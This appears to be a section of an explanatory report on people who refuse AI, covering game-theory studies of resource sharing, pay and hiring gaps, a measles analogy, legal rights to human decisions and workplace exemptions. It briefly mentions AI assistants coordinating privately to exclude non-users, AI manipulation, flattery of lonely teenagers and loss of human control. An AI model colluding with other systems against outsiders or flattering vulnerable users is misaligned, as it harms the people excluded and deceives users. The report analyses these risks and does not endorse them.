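The best argument for full refusal is that people are bad at keeping to limits. Pupils in the Turkish experiment who had used the ordinary chatbot didn't realize they had learned less. A person who can't notice the harm won't know when to stop. A complete ban doesn't require that judgement, and it is easier for a family or school to enforce. Full refusal therefore makes most sense for children learning basic skills and for adults who have tried limits and failed, and least sense for a seriously ill person whose doctors can't find the cause.

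| Threat | Does refusing AI lower one's own exposure? | What still reaches the refuser | Would limited or verified use do as well? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Yes in direct conversation, less so overall | Friends, media, officials and undisclosed bots | Often, if people avoid persuasive topics and check claims |
| Loss of skill | Yes | Advice from professionals whose own skills have faded | Probably, if people keep practising unaided |
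| Shared error | Partly, but the refuser may make more mistakes alone | Errors by doctors and institutions that use the same model | Better, if people judge first and compare afterwards |
| Job loss | No | Decisions by employers and clients | Neither prevents it |
| Cyberattack | Slightly | Fraud, and attacks on banks and hospitals | Nearly, if the AI has no access to accounts or files |
| Engineered disease | No, without physical isolation | Infection | Neither prevents it |
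| Loss of human control | No | Harm to the whole society | Neither protects an ordinary user |

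## How refusal can divide a population and expose the refusers

Refusing AI does not protect people from most of what others do with it, and it can create new dangers. Refusers may lose out to people who use AI. A community of refusers may share a weakness that does not show up in national averages, and users and refusers may come to treat each other as enemies.

### A game with more players than chairs

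*MAD Chairs* (Santos-Lang and Homan, 2025) studies competition through a game like musical chairs. All the players pick a chair at once, and a player wins only by picking one that nobody else picked. There are more players than chairs, and the rounds continue indefinitely. MAD stands for mutually assured destruction, because players who pick the same chair all lose it. *Journalism about game theory could advance AI safety quickly* gives merging traffic and getting a word in during a conversation as everyday examples.

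With five players and four chairs, at most three players can win a round, because the other two have to share the last chair. Santos-Lang and Homan compare two rules for choosing those two. Both rank players by "debt", which grows when a player wins while others lose. Under the caste strategy, the players with the most debt each get a chair to themselves, and those with the least always share. The turn-taking strategy instead gives the unshared chairs to the players with the least debt. Players also rank the chairs by how often people have picked them, so each player can work out where to sit without discussion.

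The table shows the paper's own example after three rounds, with a prize of $10 for each win.

| Player | Won so far | Next round under caste | Next round under turn-taking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $20 | Chair B, wins | Chair B, loses |
| 3 | $20 | Chair D, wins | Chair B, loses |
| 1 | $10 | Chair C, wins | Chair D, wins |
| 2 | $0 | Chair A, loses | Chair C, wins |
| 4 | $0 | Chair A, loses | Chair A, wins |

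Players 2 and 4 never win anything if the caste strategy continues, while everyone wins about three rounds in five if the players keep taking turns. Both strategies pay out $30 a round, so turn-taking changes only who gets the money. Either is much better than having no rule. In the first three rounds of the example, the players collected only $50 of a possible $90, and players who chose at random would each win 32% of the time.

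Santos-Lang and Homan prove a conversion theorem for players who have only two strategies, caste and turn-taking, and who switch whenever switching would improve their long-run winnings. These players all end up taking turns, or getting the same results as if they did. In the proof, the lowest-ranked caste player switches first, because that player wins less than average and would gain if everyone took turns. Santos-Lang and Homan assume that the others follow.

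That assumption is the theorem's weak point. In the table, Player 4 picks chair A under either strategy, so Player 4 changes nothing by switching alone. If Players 2 and 4 switch together, Player 4 wins, and Player 1 loses by colliding with Player 2 on chair C. People at the bottom of a caste may therefore have to organize before they can change it. Santos-Lang and Homan also note that their proofs describe perfectly intelligent players and don't predict what real players will do.

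Another strategy in the paper, called gaslighting, is more worrying for a minority. Members of a group take turns among themselves, and whichever member would have lost anyway sits in an outsider's chair. The outsider loses so often that other players conclude this person can't learn the rules and stop leaving a chair free for that person. If four of the five players secretly coordinate against the fifth, they raise their own win rate from 60% to 75%. AI users whose assistants coordinated privately could do something similar to people without assistants, even unintentionally.

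Excluding outsiders stops benefiting the insiders when there are many outsiders, because each of them can spoil a chair. With four chairs and seven players, four insiders would each win only 25% of the time, compared with 43% if everyone took turns. A large group of refusers is therefore harder to exclude than a lone refuser.

### Four prices of deciding for oneself

A follow-up preprint, *The Prices of Autonomy in Resource Division*, uses computer tournaments to compare players who follow AI advice to take turns with players who decide for themselves. It names four costs:

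- The benefit of advice is what a society gives up by delaying or banning AI advice. Most of this loss falls on people who keep losing under the present arrangements.
- Collateral damage is what people who don't follow the advice lose, relative to others, as more people follow it.
- The price of your own autonomy is what one person loses by choosing alone. In the simulations it grew exponentially as more players followed the AI, which put increasing pressure on the rest to give in.
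- The price of others' autonomy is what AI users lose because other people still choose for themselves. It gives users a financial reason to ban human choice.

The last of these could happen with driving. Self-driving cars could travel closer together and cross junctions without stopping if no human drivers were on the road. Elon Musk suggested in 2015 that lawmakers might one day outlaw human driving as too dangerous. Such a ban would leave people who refuse self-driving cars with no legal way to drive.

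These harms come from simulations, and the results depend on the programmers' assumptions, most importantly that AI gives good advice about sharing. Santos-Lang and Homan asked five language models, now about two years old, to advise the players in their game. None produced both a rule as good as turn-taking and a convincing argument for it.

AI systems that decide separately can do even worse. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) had groups of three or four AI agents repeatedly choose whether to use a resource with room for only one or two of them. Larger models overloaded it 72.5% of the time and smaller ones 53.8%. If four agents each flipped a coin to decide whether to use a resource with room for two, they would overload it 31% of the time. The agents reasoned alike, so they tended to act at the same moment. The models were older, and the larger and smaller ones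 differed in more than size. A single scheduler for the whole group would avoid the problem, which suggests that the benefit comes more from coordination than from AI.

The simulations also divide a fixed number of places, so one person's gain must be another's loss, whereas in many markets both can gain. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three, where a good trade left both sides better off. When some players let an AI trade for them, it helped the players who didn't use it rather than harming them. Those players gained 21.6% more because the AI proposed better deals. Only 19% of participants preferred the version that traded for them, although it was the only one that significantly raised their group's total gains. Versions that only gave advice did less because people changed or ignored the advice.

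People have taken turns using simple rules, which weakens the final assumption, that they need a machine because keeping track of favours is too hard. According to Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990), the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, drew lots each September for a list of fishing spots, then each moved one spot east every day. A rota like this doesn't track every favour, and it becomes harder to run when strangers keep joining, but the fishers didn't have to give up their judgement to an AI. The four prices are most plausible where the resource is fixed and crowded and users coordinate through a system that refusers can't join.

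### What non-users lose in pay and hiring

Some surveys report large pay gaps between AI users and non-users. *AI is quietly redrawing career paths*, from Human Resources Director, describes a Northern Kentucky University survey of 1,000 workers and students in which frequent AI users earned $67,525 a year, about 28% more than non-users. Fortune (2026) describes a study by Google and the pollster Ipsos in which 5% of US workers counted as "AI fluent". These workers were 4.5 times as likely as those just starting with AI to report higher wages. Both surveys relied on people's own accounts of their success, and Google sells AI.

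These comparisons also mix up AI use with occupation. The Financial Times' *High earners race ahead on AI as workplace divide widens* reports that AI use differs much more between occupations than within them. Junior and senior lawyers use AI at similar rates, and both use it far more than lower-paid staff in their industry, but lawyers would earn more than those staff even if neither group used AI.

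Better evidence comes from Denmark, where researchers linked surveys of chatbot use to official employment records. *Large language models small labor market effects* found no effect on earnings or hours and ruled out effects larger than 2% after two years, including for intensive users and early adopters. The Kentucky figures imply that non-users earned roughly $52,750. A 2% gain would be about $1,050, a small part of the nearly $14,800 gap. The Danish study covers chatbots and not the AI agents that many companies now use, so the cost of refusing may have grown since.

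The penalty is clearer in hiring. Stephany, Teutloff and Leone (2026), in *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects*, showed pairs of invented CVs to 1,725 people with hiring experience and asked whom they would interview. Listing AI skills raised a candidate's chance of being chosen by 8 to 15 percentage points. It also partly or fully made up for being older or having less education. The effect was weaker for graphic designers, whose recruiters were more sceptical of AI. Microsoft funded the study, and participants had nothing at stake in choosing between invented candidates, but the random assignment of skills to CVs rules out the occupational differences that confound the pay surveys.

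Refusers may also be more likely to lose a job they already have. Human Resources Director's *Workers who skip AI tools are paying for it with their jobs* (2026) reports Gallup data showing that workers who don't use AI were significantly more likely to be laid off, especially in technology. This doesn't prove that their refusal was the reason, because employers may have been cutting the kinds of work for which AI is least useful. But open refusal is risky where managers demand AI use. According to Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026), some employers now require staff to log a set amount of time on AI platforms or use a set number of tokens, the small units of text a model processes.

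Using AI can damage a career too. *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?* (Tangermann, 2026) describes experiments in which supervisors decided whether to trust an employee's report. They trusted 68% of employees who had worked without AI and 24% of those who had used it. A worker who needs AI skills to get an interview can therefore lose a manager's trust by using them.

Refusing AI probably hurts people with less education the most. In the randomized experiment reported in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), participants with higher education outperformed the others by 0.548 standard deviations without AI but by only 0.139 with it, so AI closed about three-quarters of the gap. However, intensive users did substantially better on a later task only if they had put sustained effort into the first one. Less educated workers who refuse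 AI give up help that matters now, though they may learn little if they rely on it too heavily.

### How a good average hides an exposed group

A refuser who loses a job interview suffers alone. Refusers who live together can share a danger, as happens when a community refuses vaccines. Epidemiologists measure how contagious a disease is by R0, the average number of people whom one infected person infects when nobody is immune. If a share p of the population is immune, one infected person infects only R0 × (1 − p) others. An outbreak shrinks when that number is below one:

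R0 × (1 − p) < 1, which means that p > 1 − 1/R0

A person with measles infects an average of roughly 12 to 18 others when no one is immune, so between 92% and 94% of people must be immune to stop the disease from spreading. Two doses of the vaccine protect about 97% of those who get them, which is why health officials usually aim to vaccinate at least 95%.

The formula assumes everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. Imagine 100 towns of 1,000 people each, whose residents rarely leave, and a measles R0 of 15. In 98 of the towns, 96% of people are immune, and in the other two only 60% are. The average is 95.3%, above the 93.3% threshold. In one of the 98 well-protected towns, each case leads to 0.6 others (15 × 0.04), and the outbreak dies out. In the other two, each case leads to six others at first (15 × 0.4), and the virus would probably infect nearly all of the 400 unprotected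 people in each town it reached.

Something similar happened in Texas in 2025. About 94% of the state's kindergartners had received both doses of the measles vaccine, but in Gaines County, in West Texas, only about 82% had. In one small school district there, nearly half of the pupils had exemptions. Measles broke out in January and spread mainly through the county's close-knit Mennonite community. The state had counted 762 cases by the time it declared the outbreak over in August, more than half of them in Gaines County. Hospitals had admitted 99 people, and two unvaccinated children had died.

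Mennonite teaching does not forbid vaccination, and many Mennonites elsewhere accept it. The families around Gaines County who refused it decided for themselves, but they lived, worshipped and worked close together. Measles also reached Mennonite settlements in the Mexican state of Chihuahua. From there it spread to Indigenous people who had taken no part in the refusal, and several of them died.

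### Where the comparison with AI holds

National averages are just as misleading for AI. A survey that finds half of adults using chatbots doesn't show whether there is a church or trade in which almost nobody does. A refuser who lives among AI users can ask a neighbour to fill in an online form or pass on a fraud warning that an AI system produced, but nobody nearby can help in a community where everyone refuses. The community's businesses might also all lose customers at the same time if buyers began to insist on ordering through AI agents.

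In both cases, children live with risks that their parents chose. Some pupils whose parents keep AI from them will apply for jobs that require it. Nobody yet knows how much their inexperience will harm them, since they may be able to learn the tools in a few weeks.

The comparison with vaccination fails because people who don't use AI have nothing to transmit. An unvaccinated person can infect a baby who is too young for the vaccine, which is the main argument for compulsory vaccination. AI therefore has no equivalent of the herd immunity threshold (1 − 1/R0), the share of people who must be immune to protect everyone else. Computer security is a partial exception. If AI tools become the normal way to find and repair software flaws, criminals could take over the computers of people who refuse those tools and use them to attack others.

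Unlike refusing a vaccine, refusing AI can also benefit other people, because experts who work without AI can catch errors that its users share. The case for the measles vaccine rests on decades of evidence, whereas "AI" covers everything from useful cancer screening to a chatbot that flatters lonely teenagers, so it is sensible to refuse some of it.

Living close together makes measles more dangerous, but it can protect people who refuse AI by giving human services enough customers to stay open. Suppose a bank counter with human staff costs $300,000 a year and each customer who uses it brings in $100 a year, so it needs 3,000 customers to stay open. If 6,000 refusers are spread evenly across three cities, each city has only 2,000 and all three counters close. If they all live in one city, its counter can stay open.

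### Whether refusers could become a hostile bloc

People who lose jobs or status to AI might organize against it and against those who profit from it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes Kulveit and colleagues' account of gradual disempowerment for describing a society that slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. Jedlička expects some groups to mobilize against AI and others to mobilize in response, possibly with major social conflict. The expectation of very powerful AI could cause a sudden break in society, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity", before such a system existed. Jedlička uses history to show what could happen and does not estimate how likely it is.

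Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig found in 2021 that western Europeans whose jobs were more vulnerable to industrial robots were more likely to support the radical right. But radical-right parties campaigned mainly against immigration and hardly mentioned robots. This suggests that automation can make people angry enough to change their votes without uniting them against machines, because whom they blame depends partly on the explanations politicians offer.

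American politicians have begun to blame AI, but opinion about it does not yet divide neatly by party. Democrats and Republicans differ by only a few points on whether AI is moving too fast, but by much more on how serious its risks are. People can also disagree widely without making their opinions part of their identity. Sara Hobolt, Thomas Leeper and James Tilley found in *Divided by the Vote* (2021) that such identities did form after Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. Many people called themselves Leavers or Remainers, thought more highly of their own side's character and disliked the other side. These loyalties cut across the political parties.

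The referendum forced everyone to choose one of two sides on a single day, but AI has forced no such choice. A person can use AI at work, refuse it at home and vote against a data centre. Most Americans who don't use chatbots are uninterested in them, and hardly any say that fear of being judged is a major reason. If people minded their son or daughter marrying someone from the other side, that would be a convincing sign of a new identity. The supervisors' reactions to employees who used AI suggest that some mistrust already exists, but those supervisors were judging how a piece of work had been done, and may only have thought that AI made the report less reliable.

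If refusing AI became a sign of group loyalty, the refusers could suffer most. Jacob Wallace and colleagues (2023) compared deaths among registered voters in Ohio and Florida during the Covid-19 pandemic. Once all adults could get a vaccine, the excess death rate was 43% higher among Republicans than among Democrats, and the gap was concentrated in counties with low vaccination rates. The study lacked individual vaccination records, so it can't prove that refusal caused the difference. Still, it suggests that people could be harmed if they turned down a useful medical AI system because the other side liked it. Such mistakes would be especially hard to correct in groups that shut out rival opinions.

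AI users could also become hostile to refusers. If refusers slow traffic or make shared systems less efficient, users will have an incentive to ban human choice, as in the simulations. They may call the refusers selfish, and the refusers may say the same of people who would take away their right to decide.

### People who never had a real choice

A hostile public may treat all non-users as opponents of AI, including the many whom the technology has shut out. Among blind and low-vision job seekers, for example, it can be hard to tell who opposes AI and who has been shut out. Imteyaz, Liang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 of these job seekers in 2024, ten of whom were unemployed, for *AI-Mediated Hiring and the Job Search of Blind and Low-Vision Individuals*.

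Some people refused AI on principle. One woman avoided it in her job search because she didn't want employers to use it on her, and she hoped to set an example. She feared that software would reject every applicant who said they couldn't drive, whereas a person might still call her for an interview. The researchers call her approach "strategic refusal".

Others used AI to get past the employers' AI. They asked ChatGPT which keywords a screening system might look for, or used a word-cloud generator to find the most common words in a job advertisement. But the tools often worked poorly. LinkedIn's AI wrote one applicant a profile that listed programming languages the applicant didn't know, and another job site recommended work that a blind person couldn't do. Screen readers, which read a page aloud, worked with only some AI tools.

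Imteyaz and colleagues conclude that refusal among blind and low-vision job seekers is often hard to separate from exclusion, because they may be rejecting tools that never fully worked for them. A sighted person who refuses AI can still fill in the application form, but the form itself may stop a blind person. Earlier research cited in the study found that only 28% of blind and low-vision job seekers could complete applications on their own. The study's 17 participants were fairly comfortable with technology, so people with fewer digital skills probably face worse problems.

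Exclusion extends well beyond disability. According to *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), 51.8% of workers in South Korea used generative AI for work, but use fell with age after the thirties and was much lower among people without a college degree. People with less education stand to gain the most from AI's help but are the least likely to use it. Some have surely chosen not to, and others have jobs where a chatbot is of little use. But when a group is both less likely to use AI and less able to get training, it would be a mistake to count all its non-users as refusers.

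One way to tell people who refuse AI from people who lack access to it is to offer them a free tool that works with their equipment, along with some training. Those who still decline are refusing. Those who accept needed access, which a campaign for the right to avoid AI would not have given them. Both groups would benefit if a human read their job applications.

### Rights to a human decision

The European Union offers the clearest legal protection. Under Article 22 of its data protection law, the GDPR, people have a right not to be subject to a decision made solely by a machine if it has legal or similarly serious effects. The article makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorized by law. Where a company relies on consent or a contract, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the result.

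A company can try to get around the word "solely" by having an employee approve whatever the machine recommends, but courts have sometimes rejected this. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeals court found that human involvement was little more than symbolic in some of Uber's decisions to dismiss drivers for alleged fraud. Later that year another Dutch court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 for failing to give two drivers the information they were due. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision when a lender relies on it heavily.

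The drivers won with the help of a union and a campaign group, which an ordinary loan applicant seldom has. Even real human review may not help much. Ben Green examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and concluded in 2022 that people generally cannot provide the oversight those policies expect of them. Reviewers often defer to the machine, and when they overrule it they are not reliably right. The United States has no general federal right of this kind. The White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* proposed a human alternative, but it was not binding.

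Rights to deal with the state offline are an older form of the same protection. In 2022 France's highest administrative court ruled that the government could require foreigners to apply for residence permits online only if it offered another route to those who couldn't manage the website. In December 2024 the country's official rights ombudsman reported that the online system was still violating applicants' rights on a massive scale, and that some had lost jobs or benefits because of delays. The ruling gave applicants a right to an alternative, but those who needed help quickly often couldn't get it.

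### Conscience at work

American employees can sometimes refuse AI on religious grounds. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 requires employers to reasonably accommodate sincerely held religious beliefs, and it can also cover comparable non-religious beliefs. In October 2026, David Durman, a research administrator at the University of Kentucky, became the first Humanist exempted from using AI under this law, according to *As bosses push workers to use AI* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Durman argued that Humanism requires people to take personal responsibility for the morality of their actions. Erin Maus, a software engineer in North Carolina and a Unitarian Universalist, won a similar exemption earlier that year. *The right to not use AI at work* (Nugent, 2026) notes that both employers agreed to the requests, so neither case sets a legal precedent.

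In an older case, Beverly Butcher, a coal miner in West Virginia and an evangelical Christian, refused to clock in with a hand scanner because he associated it with the biblical "mark of the beast". His employer had let two workers with injured hands type a number on a keypad instead, but refused to let Butcher do so. A jury found for him, and in 2017 an appeals court upheld an award of nearly $587,000. The Supreme Court strengthened the position of workers who refuse on religious grounds in 2023, when it ruled that an employer who rejects a request for religious accommodation must show that granting it would substantially increase the cost of doing business.

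The mine already had a keypad, so accommodating Butcher would have cost almost nothing. An engineer who refuses AI and writes code at half the speed of colleagues who use it would be much more expensive to accommodate, and an employer could reasonably argue that the burden was too great. Title VII also doesn't protect workers who object to AI because it will replace colleagues or because it copied artists' work, unless the objection is part of something like a religious belief.

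American labour law generally protects workers who strike together over their conditions, but not those who stay at work and refuse only part of the job, such as using an AI tool. A clause in a union contract offers more protection, because it covers everyone in the workplace and does not require anyone to prove that a belief is sincere. Religious exemptions help a few people with strong convictions and cooperative employers, much as the exemptions won by the Amish help members of long-established sects.

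### Paying for a human alternative

A right to human service does little good if no humans are there to provide it. France has opened more than 2,800 publicly supported counters, called France Services, where staff help people with taxes, pensions and benefits. They have made it easier for people without computers to get help. But the staff often fill in the online form for the visitor, which spares people from using a website but doesn't protect them from decisions made by software.

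While few people refuse, serving them by hand costs less than it may seem. Suppose an agency handles a million applications a year, at $1 each by AI and $20 each by hand, and 5% of applicants ask for a person. The extra cost is 50,000 × $19, or $950,000. Spread over everyone, that is 95 cents per application. If the agency charges refusers the full difference, each pays $19, and poor applicants will probably let the AI handle their applications. Officials may choose to charge refusers, as when a Minnesota county made Amish builders pay $50 extra for a paper form. The estimate leaves out the fixed cost of offices and training, which becomes harder to justify as fewer people visit.

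Some taxpayers will object to paying for other people's distaste for AI. The best answer is that a staffed counter also serves blind applicants whose screen readers don't work with the form, older people who never learned to use a chatbot, and anyone the software has misjudged. Refusers who demanded a service only for themselves would be a small group asking for a privilege. If they campaigned with people AI has excluded, they would have many more allies, and more people would use the counters, which would help keep them open.
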